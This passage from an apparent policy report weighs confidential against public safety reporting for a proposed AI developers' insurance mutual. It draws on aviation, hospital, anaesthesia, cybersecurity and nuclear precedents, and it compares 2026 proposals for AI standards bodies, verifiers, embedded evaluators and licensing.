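|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mutual's finances | Everything | Full accounts | Full accounts, through the insurance regulator | Whatever a court orders | An outline, if a rating agency publishes one |
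| A developer's policy limit | Yes | Yes | Yes, if insurance is compulsory | Yes | Only if someone announces it |
| A developer's premium | Yes | Directors only | The insurance regulator, if it asks | Possibly | No |
| A developer's safety framework | Yes | Published version | Published version, and more if it asks | Published version, and more if a court orders it | Yes, with some details removed |
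| Detailed test results | Yes | No | Some summaries | Possibly | A summary with each new model |
| An unrepaired weakness | Yes | Advice on checking for it | Usually not | Possibly, after it causes harm | No |
| A near miss | Yes, if the developer reports it | The lesson, without the name | A few kinds | Only if it is relevant to their case | Rarely |
| A serious incident | Yes | An urgent warning if they share the flaw | Yes, if it meets the legal definition | Much of the evidence | If the victim, the developer or a whistleblower reveals it |
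| Loss of cover | Yes | Yes | Yes, if insurance is compulsory | Yes | Only with a public register or an announcement |

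## Does keeping safety information private produce more learning, and what does it cost the public?

The case for keeping safety information private is that developers that don't fear blame will report more near misses, a mutual with more reports can draw better lessons, and members that apply those lessons will have fewer accidents. The case for publication is that if outsiders can read about a failure, customers can move to another developer, victims can sue, researchers can look for the cause and legislators can change the law. Developers that expect these responses will take more care.

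Nobody appears to have tested either chain on AI developers, so the evidence comes by analogy from aviation, hospitals and computer security.

### Do people report more when they feel safe?

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an air traffic controller and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but it had no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA (2021) tells this story to explain why the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976.

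Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does have that power, but it helps pay for the system and promises not to fine people or suspend their licences for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days. The promise doesn't cover crimes, accidents or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA removes the names, destroys the original reports and puts a selection of the anonymised versions in a database that anyone can search.

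The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The total had passed two million by the end of that year. People will clearly admit mistakes to a body they trust, but we can't tell from these numbers how much of that is due to confidentiality and how much to immunity. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many aircraft. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about any statistical claim that rests only on the number of reports.

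American hospitals have a similar promise but trust it less. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets them send accounts of errors to patient safety organisations, private bodies that analyse them and suggest improvements. With few exceptions, people who sue a hospital can't obtain this material, although they can get the patient's medical record. *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that more than half of acute-care hospitals worked with one of these organisations and that nearly all of those that did considered it valuable.

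HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) draws on a survey of patient safety organisations and interviews with five of them, four hospitals and outside experts. Some hospitals do not take part because they doubt that the legal protection will hold, and state courts have interpreted it in conflicting ways. Others worry that the health department will punish them for what they admit. In 2022 only three of the 44 organisations that worked with hospitals sent any data to the national database that the law created.

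The difference between aviation and hospitals may lie in who promises protection. The agency that would otherwise penalise a pilot promises not to, whereas a hospital has to guess what a judge will decide years later. An AI mutual's members would have less assurance than either, because the mutual could promise not to raise their premiums but couldn't protect them from a court or regulator. The 2005 Act also bars health insurers and regulators from acting as patient safety organisations, whereas an AI mutual would both collect members' safety reports and set their premiums.

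### Do more reports produce better lessons?

Two NASA analysts read each aviation report within five working days. If they spot a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, because NASA has no power to fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather.

NASA had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023. It issued about 1,560 of these in the last ten years, or one for every 600 reports, compared with about one for every 190 before then. The newer reports may mostly repeat known hazards, or there may be fewer new hazards left to find, but in either case the lessons haven't grown in step with the reports.

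The hospital database has an even weaker record. It received about 200,000 reports in 2022, while one patient safety organisation told HHS OIG that it collects 500,000 a year. Organisations define harm differently, so their figures are hard to combine. Experts said the published analysis was too general to help hospitals much.

One organisation gave the example of patient falls. Hospitals already report these to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, which uses the data to adjust hospitals' payments. But the organisation needed "an entirely different set of data" to work out how to prevent falls. Penalising failures and learning how to prevent them may therefore require separate records, each of which takes staff time.

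### How insurers' files became published research

Anaesthetists found a way to learn from failures without asking anyone to admit to them. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists started the Closed Claims Project, which studies malpractice insurers' files on claims that have ended. Practising anaesthetists visited the insurers' offices, read the files and summarised each case, without names, on a standard form. They excluded claims for damage to teeth, which is common but rarely serious.

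The files revealed patterns that a single hospital would probably have missed. In *Unexpected Cardiac Arrest during Spinal Anesthesia* (1988), Caplan and colleagues described 14 healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped, all from the first 900 claims. Two years later, in *Adverse Respiratory Events in Anesthesia*, they found that 522 of 1,541 claims involved breathing problems and 85% of these patients had died or suffered brain damage. Three causes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the breathing cases: too little ventilation, a breathing tube in the gullet instead of the windpipe, and difficulty inserting the tube.

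The project couldn't measure how often any of this happened, because nobody knew how many patients had received the same treatment safely, and many injured patients never make a claim. The sample also depended on which insurers opened their files, and some cases were years old by the time they closed.

Reviewers are also swayed by how a case ended. In a 1991 experiment, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge cases that were identical except for the severity of the injury. They rated the care appropriate less often, by 31 percentage points, when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one. An AI mutual's staff might make the opposite mistake and excuse bad practice in a near miss because nobody was hurt.

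The project is the best precedent for how an insurer can publish useful research without exposing its customers. But it drew on thousands of claims from many hospitals. A mutual with five members might wait years for its first large claim, so it would have to study near misses, which members can hide more easily than lawsuits.

### Did anyone become safer?

More reports don't necessarily mean less harm. In October 2008, 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered some harm from their care, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. The figure was 25% in October 2018, ten years after the patient safety organisations began work. The later study covered 770 patients, TechTarget reports, so chance could move the result by about three points in either direction, and harm may not have fallen at all.

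Hospitals seemed to get better at noticing harm over this period. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that their reporting systems picked up only 14% of harmful events. HHS OIG's later *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* put the figure at about half, though some of the rise came from also counting other ways of detecting harm. But hospitals often did nothing with what they found. They had investigated 17 of the 48 recorded events for which the inspector general had enough information, and even fewer led to any improvement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

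These results suggest that reported problems often go unfixed. They don't prove that the 2005 Act failed, because hospitals might have become more dangerous without it, and some patient safety organisations have helped their own members. A mutual might get more reported problems fixed, because it could make repairs a condition of cover.

Researchers disagree about how much anaesthesia's safety improved and why, despite its reputation as medicine's great safety success. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted standards for monitoring patients in 1986, before the Closed Claims Project had published its main papers, so the project can't have prompted them. In *Trends in Anesthesia-related Death and Brain Damage* (2006), Cheney and colleagues, who ran the project, found that death and brain damage made up a shrinking share of claims from 1975 to 2000. The trend seemed unrelated to the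 spread of new devices for monitoring oxygen and carbon dioxide. In *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?* (2002), Robert Lagasse estimated that anaesthesia still contributed to about one death in every 13,000 operations. The Institute of Medicine had put the rate at one in 200,000 to 300,000. Part of the gap comes from differences in what counts as a death caused by anaesthesia.

US airlines became much safer after 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings also improved. NASA's briefing counts its reports, alerts and studies but doesn't estimate how many accidents they prevented.

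### When lawyers keep findings off paper

Secrecy can also prevent a company from learning about its own failures. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied what happens after hackers break into a company. Lawyers usually take charge, because American law often protects their confidential advice from disclosure in court. If the lawyers also hire the forensic investigators who work out how the hackers got in, the investigators' findings may be protected too.

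Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They approached all ten law firms that appeared on more than two of 24 insurers' lists of approved lawyers, added other well-known firms, and followed up interviewees' recommendations. At least two of the three researchers attended each interview, and one took notes because recording made people uncomfortable. They later sent all interviewees a summary and asked for corrections. They acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They also didn't interview companies' general counsels.

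About half of the 23 lawyers said they normally tell investigators not to write a final report. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Several lawyers blamed a 2020 decision that made the bank Capital One hand over its report. One of them had received written reports in about 75% of cases before that decision, but now went without them in at least 75% of cases.

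Without a written report, the hacked company has little to refer to when it checks a year later whether it has fixed the problem. Staff who heard the findings may have left, and technical managers have no written recommendation to show their bosses when they ask for money. The worst failures were the least documented, because lawyers were most reluctant to allow a report when the company's security had been very poor.

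Insurers almost never received written findings either. A broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them take photographs. Insurers accepted this partly because they would have to pay if a report helped someone win a lawsuit against a policyholder, and partly because they might lose customers if they insisted on written findings.

Both sides can cite this evidence. Lawyers stopped asking for reports when they lost confidence that courts would keep them private, so stronger protection might bring the reports back. But people who already had some legal protection used it to control what the company wrote down and who could read it, so the company learned less.

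An AI mutual with no competitors could refuse to pay for an investigation that produced no written report. But its members might still prefer not to have a report if it could prove negligence and cost the mutual $2 billion.

### What happens when the results are public?

*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) comes close to a direct comparison of private and public feedback. A group of employers published safety and quality scores for 24 hospitals in one part of Wisconsin. The researchers randomly assigned the state's other hospitals to receive their scores privately or not at all. Hospitals with bad public scores made more effort to improve in the areas scored than hospitals with bad private scores.

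A follow-up found that the public scores hadn't significantly changed how many patients each hospital attracted, but managers seem to have responded to the threat to their reputation. An important weakness of the study is that the 24 hospitals with public scores weren't a random group and may have differed from the rest. The study also measured effort at first, and more effort doesn't always make patients safer.

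A larger trial in Ontario had mixed findings. Tu and colleagues randomly assigned 86 hospital organisations to have their results published either early or about 20 months later (*Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care*, 2009). Early publication didn't significantly improve overall scores for treating heart attacks or heart failure. The death rate within 30 days of a heart attack was 2.5 percentage points lower in the early group, a barely statistically significant difference. The lower death rate is hard to interpret without a clear improvement in treatment, and may be partly due to chance.

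Publication therefore seems to make managers try harder, but the evidence that it saves lives is weaker. Customers might react more strongly to bad news about an AI developer than patients did to hospital scores, because a business can often switch models faster than a patient can change hospitals. But victims who aren't customers would still depend on legislators, courts and researchers, who need safety information to act.

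Aviation's database gives some idea of who uses safety information once it is available. From 2014 to 2023, NASA ran special searches for the FAA 58 times, airlines 43 times, the board that investigates transport accidents 34 times and journalists 12 times. People also run more than 2,000 searches a month on the database's website. All of them can study the hazards without finding out which pilot made a mistake.

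### An invented example with a break-even point

Suppose the members of an AI mutual report 100 near misses a year when the reports stay private. Each report helps other members avoid the same fault, which prevents $1 million of harm on average, or $100 million in total. Publishing the reports would also let researchers, business customers and developers outside the mutual use them, preventing another $500,000 of harm per report.

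If publication did not discourage any reports, the total would rise to $150 million. Publication would still do more good if it discouraged fewer than a third of the reports, because about 67 reports would be enough to match the original $100 million. The break-even point depends on how useful each report is to outsiders.

| Extra harm prevented by outsiders, per report | Reports needed for publication to break even |
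|---|---|
| $250,000 | 80 |
| $500,000 | 67 |
| $1 million | 50 |
| $3 million | 25 |

This assumes that the missing reports are no more important than the rest, which is unlikely. Suppose ten especially alarming reports provide half of the $100 million benefit. If publication deters only those ten, the other 90 would prevent $50 million of harm among members and, at the same ratio, $25 million among outsiders. The mutual would lose 10% of its reports, but the total benefit would be $75 million, a quarter less than under secrecy.

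The calculation also leaves out any extra care that members take because they fear bad publicity. If publication made them safer, they would have fewer near misses to report. An outsider who saw reports drop from 100 to 70 couldn't tell whether members had improved or had started hiding near misses. The mutual's inspectors could find out by searching a sample of members' records for unreported incidents, much as the inspector general did with hospitals.

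### Compromises

The mutual could publish anonymised summaries. If members in the example still filed 95 reports when outsiders saw only summaries, and each summary prevented $400,000 of harm outside the mutual, the total harm prevented inside and outside it would be $133 million. That is more than under secrecy, and more than under full publication if full publication cut the number of reports to 60. The numbers are guesses, but aviation has worked this way for almost 50 years. Summaries do much less for accountability, because customers and victims can't act against a company they can't identify.

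Publishing a full account after a year would reveal the developer's name. By then the developer should have repaired the weakness and may have replaced the model, so the account would reveal fewer useful secrets. But the delay wouldn't remove the fear of lawsuits, since victims may still have time to sue. Customers would also rely on the company during that year without knowing about its failure.

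A regulator with full access could act on a danger without waiting for publication. But the hospitals' fear of their own health department suggests that members would tell the mutual less if everything went straight to an agency that could fine them. In aviation, NASA receives the reports and the FAA waives penalties. This reduces the fear of reporting, but it gives up some punishment in return for information. INPO's confidential evaluations relied on a similar bargain within the nuclear industry.

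A duty to publish serious incidents would keep the public informed about the cases that matter most to it. Aviation already treats serious cases differently, since the FAA's promise of immunity does not cover accidents, which public investigators examine. Schwarcz and colleagues propose something similar for cyberattacks. Courts would protect an investigation's working papers, whether or not a lawyer had ordered them, but the company would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Investigators could then write frankly, and victims would still get the facts they need to hold the company responsible.

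Of these four options, combining protected near-miss reports with compulsory publication of serious incidents has the best support. This requires a clear definition of "serious" and someone to enforce publication. Hospitals missed many harmful events because they defined harm narrowly. HHS OIG also found that they didn't consistently report events to outside authorities when required. An AI mutual could help enforce publication by requiring members to publish before it pays a claim, although victims might then have to wait for their money.

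The US Treasury collects sensitive information about catastrophes that haven't happened by describing an imaginary terrorist attack to insurers each year and asking what they would lose. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI.

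Since 2017, insurers have had to give the Treasury data for its terrorism insurance programme, unless they earn less than $10 million from the relevant kinds of insurance. At least 90% respond, and an outside firm combines their answers so that the Treasury sees only anonymous totals. An estimate from 2017 put the number of insurers at more than 700, whereas a voluntary exercise at Lloyd's of London involved 57 firms in 2023. Carpenter and colleagues call the process remarkably cheap, at $4 million to $7 million a year, but that figure is the government's spending on the whole programme and excludes the insurers' own costs.

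In an AI data call, insurers could estimate what they would owe if a flaw in one popular model disrupted thousands of businesses in the same week. This would help show how much AI risk is hidden in ordinary policies, and Trout also favours such exercises because they make insurers think about dangers they have overlooked. But estimates of the damage from a hypothetical event wouldn't show how likely it was or whether any developer had already come close to causing it, so a data call could only supplement incident reports.

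### Can five members stay anonymous?

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA is hard to identify among more than 100,000 reports a year, as is an insurer among the hundreds that answer the Treasury. But a single detail in a five-member mutual's public summary could identify the source, as it could in the mutual's bulletins to members. If the summary mentioned that the model's weights were public, and only one member released its weights, readers could identify the company.

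Even totals alone can reveal something about individual members. If the mutual announced six near misses in a year, a member that had reported four would know that its rivals had reported only two between them. Outsiders would probably suspect the developer with the most users.

The mutual might have to wait years to collect enough cases to combine in one summary, which is a long time in AI. It could instead accept reports from cloud companies, smaller developers and businesses that build on the models as well. Reports from dozens of organisations would be harder to trace, although a fault that only a frontier model could have would still point to one of the five.

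Individual employees would be easier to protect than companies. The five developers have thousands of staff between them, so an engineer could report a danger without the public learning who did, even if everyone guessed the company. The engineer's managers might still recognise the details, which is a good reason to have an independent body remove identifying details before the mutual's directors see the reports.

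Trying to keep a company anonymous after a serious incident might do more harm than good. Customers and journalists would start guessing which company was responsible, and four innocent developers would share the blame until someone leaked the name. Those four would therefore have a reason to want the responsible company identified.

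## Would a mutual support government oversight or replace it?

An AI mutual could add its own inspections to those of a public regulator, do work that the regulator then drops, or fill a gap where there is no regulator. A mutual founded now would start by filling a gap, because American developers need no federal licence to train or release a frontier model. Lawmakers might later create a regulator to work alongside the mutual, or they might decide that they no longer needed one.

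### Powers that a mutual lacks

A mutual gets its authority from contracts with its members, so it can't stop a developer that is willing to go uninsured. A developer might make that choice if pausing would cost it far more than losing cover. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. Even if insurance were compulsory, a public authority would have to act against companies that ignored the law.

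A mutual also can't compel evidence from outsiders, such as a former employee, a cloud company or a developer that never joined. It can only make its members open their records. A government can demand testimony under oath and prosecute, as it did when FirstEnergy withheld information about Davis-Besse.

Most of the people an AI disaster might hurt have no vote in the mutual. Suppose a safeguard would cost the members $30 million a year, and each year would prevent $10 million of insured losses and $100 million of harm that nobody could make the members pay for. If they adopted it, they would lose $20 million a year, although society as a whole would gain $80 million. A regulator could require the safeguard anyway.

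### How the NRC used INPO's work

The best evidence on whether private inspection displaces public inspection comes from nuclear power. In 1990 two members of Congress, Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey, worried that the NRC was treating INPO's inspections as a substitute for its own. They asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. Its auditors spent eight months reading files at both organisations and interviewing their staff. They studied how the two bodies worked together but did not try to measure the effect on safety.

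GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) reports no evidence that the NRC was then relying on INPO's evaluations instead of inspecting plants itself, though the NRC had done so to some extent in the past. After Three Mile Island, the NRC sent teams to examine how well operators managed their plants. The teams visited three plants in fiscal year 1979, five in 1980 and ten in 1981. In 1982 the NRC cut the programme to three to six visits a year because INPO was doing similar evaluations, which NRC staff considered more comprehensive than their own.

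This was a small cut for an agency that carried out thousands of other inspections a year. But one of the teams' jobs was to judge how effective INPO was, so the NRC reduced its check on INPO just as it began to depend on INPO more.

The lost visits may not have been very valuable. One of the remaining teams inspected Davis-Besse in the summer of 1984 and didn't foresee the equipment failures that later disabled the system supplying water to the plant's steam generators. The NRC then replaced these visits with close inspections of the equipment itself, which it could do because it still had its own inspectors. An agency that had handed the whole job to INPO would have found it harder to notice the weakness and design better inspections.

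The NRC could see INPO's findings but could make only limited use of them. From August 1990, its inspectors at each plant had to read every INPO evaluation of that plant, compare it with the NRC's own results and check that the operator had reported any serious problem. They could not keep or copy the evaluation, or use it as the basis for regulatory action. If it raised an urgent safety question, the NRC could ask the operator what it had done about the problem. Before August 1990, inspectors had largely chosen which reports to read. A House subcommittee had complained that the NRC had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire to run at full power without reviewing certain INPO reports about its safety.

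NRC staff told the auditors that INPO's findings were very general and that inspectors usually knew about serious problems already. The staff couldn't name a case in which reading an INPO evaluation had led them to pursue a safety problem. That supports the NRC's claim to be independent, but it also suggests that the agency gained little from its access to the evaluations. Under the 1990 rules, an inspector who learned that INPO had given a plant its worst grade could tell a supervisor, but the NRC could not base an order on the grade.

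The auditors' main criticism was about public warnings. When the NRC found a problem that might affect several plants, it normally published an information notice. It issued about 90 a year, but over two years it dropped about 12 because INPO had already warned the industry. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about wrongly adjusted relief valves when INPO sent operators a report on the same fault. The NRC abandoned its notice, and because INPO's report was confidential, the public received no warning.

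The NRC also sometimes dropped a notice because a reactor manufacturer had already warned operators, but in those cases it published the manufacturer's warning. When it dropped a notice to avoid duplicating INPO's work, the public got less information. The loss was limited because operators still had to file public reports of individual events, but outsiders could read about a fault at one plant without learning that the NRC thought other plants might have it too. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already covered the same problem.

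INPO's evaluations also went to NEIL, as in the Peach Bottom case. GAO says that liability insurers did not receive them, but it confusingly lists NEIL among those insurers. If GAO is right about the liability insurers, those responsible for paying the public's claims had no direct access to the industry's most candid assessments.

The 1991 review is reassuring about cases where the regulator is already strong. INPO displaced only a little of the work of the NRC, which had its own inspectors, a legal duty to protect the public and the power to close plants. The review is much weaker evidence about AI in the United States, where a mutual might be set up before any comparable agency exists and make one seem unnecessary.

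### Objections to private oversight

Critics of industry self-regulation worry that the largest companies will control it, and in a mutual those companies could keep safety standards low. Trout points out that courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If one member's research raises the usual standard of care, the others become easier to sue. A monopoly insurer might therefore help careless members reach the current standard but resist raising it.

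Strict liability, which he favours, would stop low standards from protecting developers. But the mutual can't change the law, and its members might lobby against strict liability.

Smaller developers worry about being shut out. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the dominant American developers of using safety as a pretext to form a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published in September 2026, he accepts that AI needs rules but objects to letting a few companies write them. His main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, gave official status to three rating agencies without publishing criteria for how others could qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. The companies selling securities paid for the ratings, and the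 agencies gave top grades to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, and he was writing about standards and relaxing competition law, not about an insurer. But his objection would be stronger against a mutual if insurance were compulsory, because a company that couldn't get cover would have to stop work. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that he wants solutions to come from the public and government, in consultation with industry.

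Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic have since found some common ground. In November they were among ten AI companies that signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with six governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to follow common technical standards and allow some independent testing, though it isn't clear how anyone will enforce this. Cohere seems willing to accept the same rules as its larger rivals when governments take part.

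Trout argues that his mandate's ban on pure captives would protect smaller developers by pushing the largest ones into the same mutual as their rivals. This works only if the mutual must admit any developer that meets its standards, since the largest developers could otherwise exclude competitors.

Insurers might also lobby to limit their customers' liability. Trout offers three reasons not to worry too much: lawyers for injured people push against such limits, courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. These reasons are less convincing for an AI mutual, because its owners would be the companies facing the lawsuits. A cap on liability, which the nuclear industry already has, would save them money both as defendants and as insurers.

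A concern that is harder to dismiss is that government might never learn to judge frontier models if private inspectors did it instead. Trout replies that private and public regulation can strengthen each other. Companies police themselves better when they fear that the government will step in, and insurers sometimes develop a safety measure and lobby to make it compulsory, as they did with airbags. He adds that a government agency would also struggle to judge AI risks, because nearly all the experts work in the industry.

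In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) makes the related argument that a government requiring insurance mainly has to set the amount of cover and check that insurers can pay, neither of which takes expertise in AI. That makes insurance easier to introduce, but a government that checked only insurers' finances would have few people able to tell when the insurers' technical judgments were wrong.

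A certificate of insurance might also make the public feel safer than it should, because it shows only that somebody will pay for harm up to a limit. Weil concedes that for extreme catastrophes an insurer would have "no more at stake than a paid auditor", because the losses would far exceed what it could pay. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect. The certificate could also state the policy limit and the main exclusions. It should not protect a developer from lawsuits, since that would encourage companies to do only what they needed to get cover.

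### Who pays the assessor, and who pays for its mistakes

Other proposals from 2026 would also have outsiders or industry bodies judge AI developers. They differ in who pays for the judgment and who loses money if it is wrong. The last column of the table leaves out the victims and the responsible developer, who could lose under any of these proposals.

| Arrangement | Who pays the assessor | Who else loses money if it is wrong |
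|---|---|---|
| AI mutual | The members | The other members, up to the policy limit |
| Industry standards body | Probably the developers | Nobody automatically |
| Independent verification organisations | The developer seeking certification | The verifier, if it loses its licence or its customers |
| Embedded evaluators | Not settled | Nobody automatically |
| White House accord | Not settled | Nobody automatically |
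| Public licensing | Not settled | Executives who approved the model carelessly, and any compensation fund |

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed such a body in July. He thought industry would have to provide most of its money so that it could hire leading experts and pay for large tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

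That month the Trump administration was also considering an independent regulator along these lines, as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on one.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now intend to set up the standards authority without the government and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet explained how it would enforce its rules,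 and there was no sign of a launch by late November.

FINRA works in large part because of federal oversight. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to belong to it, and the SEC supervises it and approves its rules. Without similar laws, an AI developer could leave a body whose standards it disliked. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards, according to The Standard's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount*.

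Independent verification organisations would be private companies that governments license to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire one to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five of these organisations.

Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, which would encourage verifiers to be lenient, as it did with the credit-rating agencies. Governments could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but they would need expertise to recognise leniency, and they had hoped to avoid building that expertise. He prefers insurers because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. As evidence he cites Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, which began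 in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed to know whether electrical equipment was safe.

Weil's argument supports an independent insurer better than it supports a mutual. It relies on insurers competing to price risk accurately, but a mutual covering the whole industry would have no competitors, and developers would elect the board that supervised their assessors. This would give developers some influence over their own assessments, though each would share the cost if the assessors were too lenient with a rival.

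Embedded evaluators work inside a developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and access to internal systems, but they can't see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, still needs approval to publish.

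OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, and it isn't settled who will fund the evaluations, according to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

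A mutual could work well with embedded evaluators. METR can publish its findings, but unlike a mutual, it doesn't pay for the damage if it misses a danger. A mutual would probably publish little on its own, but if it hired independent evaluators and guaranteed their right to publish, the public would learn more and the members would still have money at stake in the quality of the assessment.

The White House accord of 29 September adds little enforcement because it is voluntary. The companies that signed it pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its November agreements as a way of keeping that pledge. This shows that a voluntary pledge can have some effect, but also that companies have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as keeping it.

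Public licensing would go much further. The article in Common Dreams proposes that Congress require frontier developers to hold a federal licence before selling shares to the public. The licence would require independent evaluation of each model before release, as well as insurance and compensation funds in proportion to the harm the developer could do. The government could also order a pause in training, regardless of the developer's contracts for computing power. Executives who declared a model safe without due care would be personally liable, and neither the company nor its insurers could pay on their behalf.

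A licensing agency could stop a company, which a mutual cannot do. But it would need to hire scarce experts, and it would not lose money itself if it were too lenient or too strict. Compensation funds can also weaken safety incentives. Trout expects the worst moral hazard from funds such as the American oil-spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, however careful the company is. He thinks such funds are reasonable only alongside strict regulation, which the licensing proposal would provide.

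### Safeguards for the public

Public directors would give outsiders a voice in the mutual. Public directors outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. INPO's founders rejected outside directors, and AI developers might also object to outsiders voting to spend members' money. As a compromise, the mutual could let members decide on calls and refunds but weaken a safety standard only if most of the public directors agreed.

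Open membership would answer part of Gomez's complaint. The mutual could publish its conditions for joining and let a rejected developer appeal to a body that its competitors don't control. The mutual could also publish its safety standards while keeping each member's test results private. Outsiders could then judge whether the standards were demanding, and smaller developers could prepare to meet them.

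A regulator would need better access to evaluations than the NRC had to INPO's. It should be able to keep a copy of any finding that reveals a serious danger and act on it, even if routine near-miss reports remain protected. Evaluators have also asked for safeguards. METR wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators need enough resources and that their findings must influence a developer's decisions.

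The regulator should keep some of its own inspectors. They could repeat a sample of the mutual's inspections each year and compare the results, which would check the mutual's work and preserve expertise within government. The regulator could also follow GAO's advice and publish its own warnings even when the mutual has already alerted its members.

Congress could order an outside review every few years, like the one Kostmayer and Markey ordered when INPO was about ten years old. The reviewers could count the inspections and public warnings that the regulator had dropped because of the mutual, and find out which developers the mutual had turned away. Any exemption from competition law could expire unless Congress renewed it after reading the results.
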